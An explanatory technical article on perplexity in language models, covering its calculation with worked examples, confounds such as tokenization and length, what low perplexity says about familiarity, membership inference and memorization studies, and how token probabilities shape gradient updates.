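# Perplexity as a measure of how familiar a text is to a language model, and its use in choosing training data

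## Negative log-likelihood and perplexity, with a worked example

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model is a program that reads the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities the model gave to what actually came next into a single number. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and there is no upper limit. Engineers mostly use perplexity to compare models on the same text. It can also rank texts for a single model, and many researchers read a low score as a sign that a text is familiar to the model. Some choose training data on that basis, though they disagree about whether to keep the texts with low, middling or high scores.

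In 1977 Jelinek and colleagues, speech recognition researchers at IBM, argued that perplexity is a better measure of "equivalent choice" than vocabulary size or the number of words that can follow at each point, neither of which captures how hard a recognition task is. One task they listed had a vocabulary of 1,000 words but a word perplexity of only 21.11.

### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

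A model reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At every position it computes one score for each vocabulary entry and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" and "clear" should get far more probability than "refrigerator". The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end.

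Training sets these probabilities. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the tokens in a large, general body of text more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues training on example prompts and responses.

Selecting data by perplexity requires a model to score the text. This can be the target model, which will train on the selected data, or a separate reference model, which is used only for scoring. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a reference model with 125 million parameters on one part of a dataset and used it to score the rest. They then trained target models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on half of the scored data (a selection ratio of 0.5). In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) instead scored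 the training data with the model they were about to fine-tune. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same document can score low under one model and high under another.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token, also called its surprisal or its loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

NLL(xₜ) = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token with probability 1 has an NLL of 0. At probability 0.5 the NLL is 0.69, at 0.02 it is 3.91, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the NLLs of the tokens in a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. That sum grows with every token, so comparing texts of different lengths requires the mean. *PPL-Factory* (Zhang and Gross, 2026), for example, writes the fine-tuning loss as a sum over the response tokens but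 ranks training examples by a mean.

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean. For a sequence of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Equivalently, the perplexity of a sequence of N tokens is the N-th root of the inverse of its probability, which is the geometric mean of the inverse token probabilities. The perplexity of a single token is one divided by its probability.

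Because of the exponential, perplexity can be read as an effective number of equally likely choices. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A second model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, and its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89. It predicts this text about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 1.89 words, even though three are possible at every step. Perplexities on real text are larger. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962, the one that also used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two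 words had 109.

### Five tokens

Take a sequence of five tokens to which a model gives the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.9.

| Token | Probability | NLL | Share of the total loss | Token perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 4% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 14% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.912 | 78% | 50.00 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2% | 1.11 |

The summed NLL is 5.039 and the mean is 1.008, so the perplexity is exp(1.008) = 2.74. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the same answer, since their product is 0.00648 and the fifth root of 1/0.00648 is 2.74.

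The sequence's perplexity of 2.74 doesn't describe any of its tokens well. The fourth token accounts for 78% of the loss, while the other four are fairly easy to predict, with a perplexity of 1.33 between them. A sequence in which the model gives every token a probability of 0.365 also has a perplexity of 2.74, but contains no surprising token. A selection method that scores whole sequences by perplexity would rank the two equally. A method that drops individual tokens with a perplexity above 10, for example, would remove one token from the first sequence and none from the second.

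Averaging the five token perplexities, instead of averaging the losses and then taking the exponential, gives 11.1. This is a different statistic from the text's perplexity, and it weights the fourth token even more heavily because that token contributes 50 of the 55.5 total.

### Why two scores may not be comparable

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause the best-known problem. Suppose the five tokens above spell out 20 bytes of text (a byte is a unit of computer storage, and an unaccented English letter takes one). A second tokenizer cuts the same 20 bytes into ten tokens, and a model built on it gives the whole string the same probability, 0.00648. This model predicts the text no better, but its perplexity is 1.66 instead of 2.74 because the same total loss is averaged over ten tokens instead of five. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) points out that token perplexity is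 therefore biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which is a property of the text alone. In the form that *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives, with the division by ln 2 converting natural-logarithm units into bits:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (mean NLL / ln 2)

Both models in the example score 0.36 bits per byte. A related measure is byte-level perplexity, which *zip2zip* (2025) computes by raising the token perplexity to the power of one over the average number of bytes per token. Both models have a byte-level perplexity of 1.29. Some papers divide by the number of words instead. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) prefers word-level perplexity as easier to interpret, but acknowledges that it reduces tokenizer bias without removing it.

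Bits per byte does not remove the tokenizer's effect either. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) tried the metric on untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A fair metric should score these models the same, since they have learned nothing. But a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte and a higher loss on each token, and the two effects do not cancel out. The untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. At a vocabulary of 200,000, two published tokenizers differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. Schaeffer and Koyejo also trained one network architecture with 85 tokenizers and found that bits per byte correlated only weakly with test scores, between +0.02 and −0.30 on four benchmarks. Bits per byte is still a much better choice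 when tokenizers differ, but small gaps between models with different tokenizers mean little.

Using one model throughout keeps the tokenizer the same, but the number of tokens per byte still varies from text to text. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the text is in a script absent from the model's training data. The tokenizer breaks such text into very small pieces, down to single bytes, which raises the token count in the denominator and makes the perplexity artificially low. Anyone who takes low perplexity to mean familiarity would then mistake completely unfamiliar text for familiar text.

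Length is another confounder. Later tokens have more text before them and are usually easier to predict. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) credits this observation to Claude Shannon in 1951, and its method therefore compares each sentence only with sentences of the same number of tokens. The first sentence of a paragraph also tends to score higher than those after it. In a short text, a single token can change the mean substantially. The fourth token in the five-token example roughly doubles the perplexity, but in a text of 500 tokens it would add less than 1%. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) plotted perplexity against length for well-written encyclopedia sentences. The scores varied very widely for sentences under 25 tokens and fell as sentences grew longer.

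Adding text can lower perplexity even if the added text is nonsense. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports that a short, meaningful Chinese sentence had a perplexity of 17.21, which fell to 5.85 when a long string of nonsense words was placed in front of it. One response is to compare only texts of similar length. *LMD3* (2024), a study of how a model's performance on a text depends on similar text in its training data, compared only texts in a range of lengths where perplexity was fairly stable. It also excluded prompts with a perplexity above 500 and responses above 60, because a few outliers distorted the averages.

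Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model sees, which the experimenter partly controls. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) gave three long-context models between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens of preceding text, and perplexity fell steadily as the context grew. In almost every setting, each doubling of the context lowered the perplexity of more than 40% of tokens, so the gain was not confined to a few that depend on something far back. Doubling always lowered the perplexity of more tokens than it raised. LongPPL, a measure in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), uses this kind of comparison to select tokens. A reference model scores each token once with the full preceding text and once with only a nearby piece. LongPPL is then the perplexity over the tokens that the full text makes clearly easier to predict, leaving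 out any that are still hard to predict with it.

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at a time, so longer texts must be split, and how they are split changes the perplexity. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* shows this by scoring the WikiText-2 test set with GPT-2, an OpenAI model that reads at most 1,024 tokens. Splitting the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens leaves the first tokens of each block with almost no context, and the perplexity is 19.44. If the window instead moves forward 512 tokens at a time, and only the tokens not yet scored count, every token after the first window has at least 512 tokens of context, and the perplexity drops to 16.44.

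Work on data selection mostly accepts the cruder method because training data comes in blocks anyway. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, joined all their documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens, which they scored and then kept or discarded whole. Zhang and Gross use blocks of the same size for general text. Equal blocks remove most of the length problem, but a block may hold the end of one document and the start of another, so that its score describes neither. Ankner and colleagues scored each text sample by its own length, so the length effect can still affect their scores.

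Fine-tuning data can be scored as a whole or in parts. Suppose the first three of the five tokens are a prompt and the last two are the response. The perplexity of the whole is still 2.74, but the prompt alone has a perplexity of 1.41, and the response, given the prompt, has 7.45. SFT normally trains only on the response, so the response score is the natural one to use. If both parts go into the mean, a long, easy prompt can make a hard response look easy. For mathematics problems, Zhang and Gross score the reasoning steps and the final answer separately. Otherwise, an answer of a few tokens would barely affect the average when the derivation is long.

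### Loss and entropy

Loss depends on the token that occurs. Entropy describes the model's prediction before that token is known, and measures how widely the probability is spread:

entropy = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The fourth token of the example, which had a probability of 0.02, shows how loss and entropy can differ. The model might have put the other 0.98 on one wrong token, a confident mistake with an entropy of only 0.10. Or it might have spread its probability evenly over fifty tokens, for an entropy of 3.91. The loss is 3.91 in both cases, so neither the token's perplexity nor the sequence's can distinguish them. If the next token were drawn from the model's own distribution, its loss would equal the entropy on average, so a loss far above the entropy suggests a confident error.

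In this literature, entropy also means the unpredictability of the language itself. A model's cross-entropy, its mean loss over a very long sample of text, cannot fall below the entropy of the source that produced the text, so it gives an upper bound on that entropy. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, used a model that predicts each word from the previous two to show that the entropy of printed English is at most 1.75 bits per character. Better models can lower this bound, but not to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable for any reader. A high loss can therefore come from the text as well as from gaps in what the model has learned.

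### Conventions and misprints

The base of the logarithm doesn't affect perplexity, provided the exponential uses the same base. The mean loss of the five tokens is 1.008 with natural logarithms and 1.454 with base-2 logarithms, and e^1.008 and 2^1.454 both equal 2.74. Mixing the bases gives the wrong value, as 2^1.008 is only 2.01. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) uses base 2 throughout, so its definition is correct. Ankner and colleagues write perplexity as 2 to the power of the NLL without giving the base of their logarithm. Jurafsky and Martin do much the same in a chapter that elsewhere uses "log" without a base to mean the natural logarithm. Mixing bases would not change the ranking of texts, but it would matter when applying a fixed cut-off or comparing figures from different papers.

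Wu and colleagues print an incorrect formula for perplexity. It has the minus sign outside the exponential and no logarithm, which makes it −exp of the mean probability. For the five tokens that gives −1.87, but perplexity can never be below 1. The error seems to be only in the printed formula, because the surrounding text refers to negative log probabilities and the paper reports positive averages, such as 4.83 and 1.16, which the formula could not produce.

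It is also unclear whether their averages were taken before or after the exponential. The caption describes them only as "averaging the sum of each sentence's perplexity over the token perplexity score". Other papers state the procedure but mix methods. *Jet-Long* (2026), which tests models on long books, averages perplexity across 100 books, then takes a geometric mean over context lengths and an arithmetic mean over models. An arithmetic mean of perplexities is never lower than the exponential of the mean loss over the same items, and the gap widens with the spread of the scores. A few very hard texts can therefore make a dataset look much less predictable when perplexities are averaged directly than when losses are averaged first.

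## What low perplexity does and does not say about familiarity

A text can have low perplexity for at least four reasons. The model may have trained on that exact text or on a lot of similar text. The text may be so simple or repetitive that almost any model would predict it well. Or the model may have written the text itself, so that it consists of tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Calling a low-perplexity text "familiar" usually implies that the model trained on it or on something similar, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone which reason applies.

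### The text itself and text like it

Measuring how much training on a text lowers its perplexity requires two models that differ only in whether they trained on it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and its order. This let them rerun training on the last 50 billion tokens with small changes. They grouped documents into 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and how well the model already predicted them. From each pair, they randomly chose one document to replace some of the original training text and left the other out. They then compared the result with the institute's own run.

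Among 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, training on one document of a pair once lowered its mean loss by 0.0221 relative to its partner, which was left out of training. That is a drop in perplexity of about 2%. But the partners had also become easier to predict. For research papers from the online archive arXiv, the loss on the left-out papers fell by 0.0421, probably because the altered run contained 60.8 million tokens of inserted arXiv papers. Training on a paper itself lowered its loss by only a further 0.0232, so training on similar papers had almost twice the effect. This compares one paper with a whole collection, but pretraining data normally does contain many texts similar to a given document.

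The effect of training on the text itself grew in proportion to the number of exposures. For papers inserted 32 times, it lowered log perplexity by 0.726 nats, which roughly halves perplexity. Later training weakens the effect. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak gain at the end of training.

### Five hard cases

A famous speech appears on so many websites that a model trained on web text has probably trained on it hundreds of times. If the speech has very low perplexity, the reason is very likely that the model trained on the speech itself, so it is accurate to call the speech familiar to the model.

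In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 200,000 passages with GPT-2 and inspected those with the lowest perplexity. They found the entire text of the MIT licence, a standard notice in open-source software that occurs thousands of times in GPT-2's training data. The notice would also have a low perplexity in a program written after GPT-2 was trained, because the wording is standard. The low score shows that the model has learned the wording, but it is not evidence that the model trained on that particular file.

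One word repeated a thousand times can have even lower perplexity, whether or not any such text was in the training data. Suppose the first three occurrences have losses of 10, 5 and 2, and each of the other 997 has a loss of 0.01. The perplexity is then 1.03, because the context alone makes almost every word predictable. Most of the low-perplexity passages that Carlini and colleagues rejected as not memorized were repetitions of this kind, such as "I love you" over and over. They consider the low perplexity a fault in the model, since such text is very rare. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* that repetitive noise in web text often passes for valid text when perplexity is the criterion, citing Holtzman and colleagues (2020).

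A model that hasn't trained on a string of random hexadecimal digits can't do better on average than a probability of 1 in 16 per digit, which is a loss of 2.77, because the string has no pattern to exploit and similar text doesn't help. A low perplexity on a random string is therefore close to proof that the model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues recovered 128-bit identifiers from GPT-2 that occurred in only one training document. GPT-2 had trained on them more than once, though, because its training went through the data about 12 times and an identifier can occur repeatedly within a document. A high perplexity is only weak evidence that a model never trained on a string, since the model may have seen it just once. If that lowered the loss by about 0.02 per token, as Banaei and colleagues measured for ordinary documents, the string would still look completely unfamiliar.

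Well-written text will usually have a high perplexity if its language is rare in the model's training data. Seo and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a filter that replaces perplexity with the frequency of a document's tokens in the corpus, which takes less compute. When they added Chinese text amounting to 1% of an English corpus, the filter classed nearly all of it as noise. Once the proportion exceeded 20%, the filter began to accept it. Only the amount of Chinese text had changed, not its quality. However, perplexity can be artificially low even in an unfamiliar language if the tokenizer splits its script into single bytes.

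### Using perplexity to detect training data

Membership inference means deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest test flags every text with a perplexity below some threshold.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on text that GPT-2 had written. They generated three sets of 200,000 passages, each 256 tokens long. For the first set, they sampled every token from the 40 most probable. For the second, they flattened the probabilities for the first 20 tokens to get more varied openings. For the third, they had the model continue a few tokens of real web text. They ranked each set by six scores, took 100 of the top 1,000 passages under each score, and checked them using web searches and GPT-2's training data. The table gives the number of memorized passages out of each 100.

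| Score | Top-40 sampling | Varied openings | Web-text openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Comparison with a lower-case copy | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Comparison with GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Comparison with GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Comparison with compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Perplexity alone was the worst measure for finding memorized text under every sampling method tested. With top-40 sampling, 91 of the 100 passages selected for low perplexity were not memorized, so text a model generates can have very low perplexity without being copied from its training data.

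The comparisons work better because they cancel part of what makes a text easy for any model. For compressed size, Carlini and colleagues divided the logarithm of the perplexity by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard compression library. Zlib replaces a string that has already occurred with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks dramatically. Suppose two passages both have a mean loss of 0.2, but one repeats a phrase and compresses to 40 bytes while the other compresses to 160. The second passage's ratio is four times lower, which marks it as the likelier copy. (The loss is a mean and the compressed size a total, so the ratio also falls with length and is fair only between texts of similar length.)

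The zlib score removes only part of the simplicity effect, because zlib has no model of grammar or stock phrases. A licence notice has little repetition, so it compresses about as well as ordinary prose and is still flagged as suspicious. The score mostly turned up common text such as licences and news headlines, and just one random-looking string.

Comparing against a second language model corrects for more, because the second model also assigns low perplexity to grammatical sentences and well-known phrases. The method found 13 random-looking strings with one of the two smaller GPT-2 models as the comparison and 10 with the other. Later tests usually subtract the second model's loss from the first's. Some data selection methods also use this difference, called the excess loss. But the subtraction can hide familiarity, because if both models have learned the text, both losses are low and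 the difference is close to zero.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, which needs no second model. It averages the log-probabilities of only the K% least likely tokens, with K set to 20. The idea is that unseen text tends to contain a few tokens to which the model gives a very low probability, while text from the training data contains fewer. In the earlier five-token example, only the fourth token counts, with a loss of 3.91. The sequence with a probability of 0.365 at every token has the same perplexity but a Min-K% loss of 1.01, so the test would rate it as more likely to be training text.

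Shi, Ajith and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a benchmark of 394 Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 and 394 about events from 2023 onwards. The models had probably trained on the first group and could not have trained on the second. They report AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Min-K% averaged 0.72 and perplexity 0.67. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% tends to wrongly flag unseen text made up of common words as training text.

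### Why the tests do so poorly on large models

Splitting texts by date causes a more serious problem, because newer texts can be harder to predict whether or not the model trained on them. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and trained on a public collection called the Pile. In the first test, the training and unseen texts both came from the Pile, so they did not differ in date. On Wikipedia articles, the largest model gave an AUC of 0.516 for perplexity, 0.517 for Min-K%, 0.524 for the zlib ratio and 0.579 for comparison with a second model. Results were similar on text from other sources, except code from GitHub, where the zlib ratio reached 0.690. When the unseen Wikipedia articles were replaced with ones created from August 2023 on, the AUC rose to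 0.680 for perplexity and 0.796 for the second-model comparison. The newer articles contained new names and topics, which made them harder to predict. WikiMIA uses the same kind of split, so part of its 0.72 may have the same cause.

Duan and colleagues give two explanations for the near-chance results. Large models train on each text in an enormous dataset only about once, so each text leaves little trace, and unseen text overlaps heavily with training text. In research papers from PubMed Central, on average 41% of the 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive words) in an unseen text also occur in the training data. Keeping only unseen papers with at most 20% overlap raised the AUC for perplexity from 0.506 to 0.780. Perplexity therefore depended much more on how similar a text was to the training data than on whether the text was in it.

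They also replaced a single random token in texts the model had trained on. At a threshold where the second-model comparison wrongly flagged 10% of unseen texts as training data, it flagged fewer than 1% of the edited texts. It was therefore less likely to flag the edited texts than new ones, even though the model had seen the edited texts by any ordinary standard.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used one of the strongest tests available. Each test used 128 reference models, trained on random halves of the data, to learn how the loss on each text differs between models that did and didn't train on it. The study trained more than 4,000 reference models in total. Even with this test, the AUC never reached 0.7 for models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters that went once through a dataset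 of the recommended size. The signal was clearly stronger after a second pass. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half of it.

A test can detect that a model was trained on a text even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 passages their test rated most likely to be training data really were, but they could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

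*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the results of tests for whether a text was in the training data depend on the choice of unseen texts. It ran 18 such tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, matching training and unseen texts on quality, date and vocabulary where possible. The zlib ratio was among the best, with an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for perplexity. Curated mathematics problems raised these averages considerably. The more effective tests averaged 0.88 on one set of grade-school problems but only 0.57 on web pages about mathematics. Repetition does not explain the gap, since general web text had more copies per item in the training data and reached only 0.62.

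Banaei and colleagues matched their pairs on difficulty as well, and the results fell almost to chance, at 0.519 for perplexity, 0.517 for the zlib ratio and 0.527 for Min-K%. The best test without a second model reached 0.566 by comparing the loss on each token with the entropy of the model's prediction at that position. They conclude that such scores mainly rank texts by how surprising they are to the model. This could partly explain the higher figures in *OLMo-Detect*, although the two studies also differ in their texts and in how often the models saw them.

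Subtracting the loss under the institute's original run, a nearly perfect comparison model, raised the AUC to 0.767. But a threshold that flagged 1% of unseen documents flagged only 3.8% of the documents in the training data.

Training on a collection of documents is easier to detect than training on a single one. With that comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one document from each pair. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, likewise argue that the tests work on large models only when they combine evidence from multiple documents. But adding documents does not remove the effect of similar text. Without properly matched unseen documents, an auditor could conclude that a model trained on a set of papers when it had trained on other papers in the same field.

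### Predicting memorization before fine-tuning

Perplexity is much better at predicting what a model will memorize. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models on a million sequences at a time, each 128 tokens long, from web text, books, code, mathematics, emails and chats. They counted a sequence as memorized if the fine-tuned model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences that the model could already complete before fine-tuning. Pythia 1.4B memorized between 0.015% of sequences (web text) and 4.59% (emails).

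They then trained a classifier to predict these outcomes from measurements on the base model alone. Perplexity, together with the variance of the loss across tokens, gave AUCs of 0.865 to 0.995 depending on the source. Adding measurements of how the model responds to a gradient step (a small adjustment of the weights to reduce the loss on the sequence) raised the range to 0.900 to 0.999. Compressed size was a much weaker predictor, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.78. Removing the 10% of code sequences with the highest predicted risk cut memorization in Qwen-2.5 1.5B from 3.72% to 1.87%, whereas removing a random 10% left it at 3.65%.

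Borkar and colleagues distinguish four routes to memorization. In the first, the sequence already has a mean loss below 0.1 in the base model, which is a perplexity below 1.11. They sort the other sequences by how much one gradient step lowers the loss, compared with sequences that start at a similar loss. Drops in the top quarter count as fast, those in the bottom quarter as slow, and the rest as moderate.

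Across three models and six sources, 1% to 27% of memorized sequences had a starting loss below 0.1. Among memorized sequences from code, mathematics, web text and books, the loss dropped fast for 39% to 78% and slowly for 1% to 10%. The slow group was larger for chats, at 21% to 26%, and chats were also the hardest to predict. So very low starting perplexity can lead to memorization, but most memorized sequences start above the cut-off. The cut-off is strict, though, and memorized sequences still had a lower starting perplexity on average than those that were not memorized.

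Pythia's pretraining data is public, so they could check where its low starting losses come from by counting how often the 8-grams in the last 50 tokens of each sequence occur in the Pile. For code, the median count was 97,500 among sequences with a starting loss below 0.1, against 637, 223 and 114 in the groups with fast, moderate and slow drops. For web text, the medians in the same order were 40,800, 6, 4 and 3. This is good evidence that a very low loss goes with heavy overlap with the pretraining data. However, the counts don't fully separate learned wording from simplicity, because a row of dashes or a run of zeros would also have a very high count.

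Overlap with the pretraining data did not determine which sequences the model later memorized, but memorized sequences usually overlapped more with the rest of the fine-tuning data. Among mathematics sequences whose loss dropped quickly, the median number of matching 8-grams elsewhere in the fine-tuning data was 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for others with a similar starting loss and drop. In Pythia, memorized emails did not have higher 8-gram overlap than other emails, perhaps because so many emails share headers and disclaimers, but they did have higher 32-gram overlap.

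### What "familiar" can mean

The different meanings become exact if one imagines three models. Let L be the mean loss of the actual model on a text. Let A be the loss of an otherwise identical model that trained without that text, and B the loss of one that trained without the text or anything of its kind. Then

L = B − (B − A) − (A − L)

A language model's loss on a text depends on how hard the text is for a model with no relevant training, how much training on similar text lowered the loss, and how much training on the text itself lowered it further. One word repeated a thousand times is easy to predict even without relevant training. Perplexity depends only on the final loss, so it cannot separate these three parts. Subtracting a second model's loss isolates the effect of training on the text itself only if the second model is close to what the first would have been without that text.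 The line between the text's difficulty and the gain from similar text also depends on what counts as the same kind of text, which has no single right answer.

"The text is familiar to the model" can therefore be any of four claims:

- The text was in the training data. This can be true even if A − L is close to zero, as with a document seen once, early in training.
- Training on the text made it easier to predict, so A − L is positive.
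- Training on similar text made it easier to predict, so B − A is positive.
- The model predicts the text well, so L is low.

Low perplexity establishes only the last claim. That claim holds almost by construction for a model's own writing, which is also why model-written answers tend to have low perplexity when used as fine-tuning data. The other claims need further evidence, such as a suitable comparison model or access to the training data.

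## How likely and unlikely tokens change a model's weights

Training on a text with low perplexity usually changes the model little, whatever the reason for the low perplexity, because training corrects prediction errors and such a text produces few. High perplexity is a less reliable guide to how much the model will change, because the loss on a token can grow without limit while the size of the correction levels off. How the correction changes the weights also depends on the network, the other texts in the batch and the training algorithm.

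### The gradient with respect to the output scores

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Each update moves every weight in the direction opposite its slope, and the learning rate controls how far.

The calculation starts at the output, where the model has a score z(v) for every token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

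p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over every token u in the vocabulary

If token y occurs, the loss is

−ln p(y) = −z(y) + ln Σ exp(z(u))

The first term has a slope of −1 with respect to z(y) and 0 with respect to every other score. The second has a slope of p(v) with respect to each score z(v). Adding them gives

slope for z(v) = p(v) − 1 if v is the token that occurred, and p(v) otherwise

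This list of slopes is the error vector, the predicted distribution minus a vector with 1 at the token that occurred and 0 elsewhere. If the token that occurred had probability p and the learning rate is η, a step taken directly on the scores would raise that token's score by η(1 − p) and lower each other token's score by η times that other token's probability, so the changes add up to zero.

The squared length of the error vector is (1 − p)² plus the squares of the other tokens' probabilities. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p. Their squares add up to (1 − p)² if one wrong token has all the remaining probability, and to almost zero if it is spread evenly over a large vocabulary. The length therefore lies between 1 − p and √2(1 − p). *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) gives the exact length as √(1 − 2p + Σp(v)²), where the sum is over the whole vocabulary.

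The table applies this to the five-token example.

| Token | Probability | Share of the total loss | 1 − p | Share of the summed (1 − p) | Longest possible error vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4% | 0.20 | 11% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 14% | 0.50 | 27% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 78% | 0.98 | 52% | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.14 |

The fourth token accounts for 78% of the loss but 52% of the sum of 1 − p. If its probability were one in a million instead of 0.02, its loss would rise from 3.9 to 13.8, while 1 − p would rise only from 0.98 to 1.00.

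Two texts with the same perplexity can therefore produce very different corrections. The earlier comparison sequence, with a probability of 0.365 at every token, also has a perplexity of 2.74, but its (1 − p) values add up to 3.18, compared with 1.88 here. For a given perplexity and length, the total is highest when every token has the same probability. This is because 1 − p equals 1 − exp(−loss), which rises more slowly as the loss grows. The mean of 1 − p over a text is therefore at most 1 − 1/perplexity.

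At a perplexity of 1.05, the mean is thus at most 0.05. At a perplexity of 20, it is at most 0.95 but may be far lower. For example, if a fifth of a text's tokens had a loss of 15 and the model predicted the rest perfectly, the text's perplexity would be about 20 but its mean would be only 0.2.

The mean length of the error vector over a text is also used to rank data, under the name EL2N (Error L2-Norm). Paul and colleagues proposed it for images. Marion and colleagues adapted it to text, averaging the scores of ten partly trained models that had started from different random weights, and found that it worked less well than perplexity for choosing pretraining data. EL2N is between 0.38 and 0.53 for the uneven five-token sequence and between 0.63 and 0.90 for the even one, depending on how the model spreads the remaining probability. The even sequence therefore always ranks as harder by EL2N,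 although the two sequences have the same perplexity.

### Confident mistakes

The fourth token has a probability of 0.02, and its loss is the same whether the other 0.98 is all on one wrong token or spread evenly over 49. But the error vector has a length of 1.39 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so the correction is 40% larger in the first. It lowers the one wrong token's score by as much as it raises the right one's, whereas the correction for the even spread lowers each of the 49 wrong tokens' scores slightly.

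Confident predictions still produce short error vectors on average if they are usually right. When the next token comes from the model's own distribution, the expected squared length is 1 − Σp(v)², which is 0.04 for the confident prediction and 0.98 for the spread-out one. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) shows that this expectation can't exceed 1 − exp(−entropy), so entropy limits the average correction on text the model wrote itself. On text from another source, a low-entropy prediction can be wrong much more often, and these confident mistakes produce the longest error vectors.

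### From the scores to the weights

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is the error vector multiplied by the transpose of the network's Jacobian, which lists how much each output score changes with each weight. If the Jacobian stretches any vector by at most a factor of M, the gradient is at most M times as long as the error vector. Low loss therefore guarantees a small update only if M is bounded. At a probability of 0.99, the error vector is at most a hundredth of its maximum length, but a Jacobian a hundred times larger at that position would cancel this reduction.

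The last layer of the network computes each token's score by multiplying that token's output vector by the hidden state, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute. The length of the gradient for the last layer's weights is the length of the error vector times the length of the hidden state. The gradient passed back to the earlier layers is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by predicted probability, minus the output vector of the token that occurred.

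Suppose two tokens have identical output vectors. They always get equal scores, so neither can have a probability above 0.5. When one of them is the correct token, the length of the error vector is therefore at least about 0.71. If each has a probability of 0.5, their contributions to the gradient for the earlier layers cancel, and those layers receive no gradient. Only the last layer changes, and the update moves the two vectors apart.

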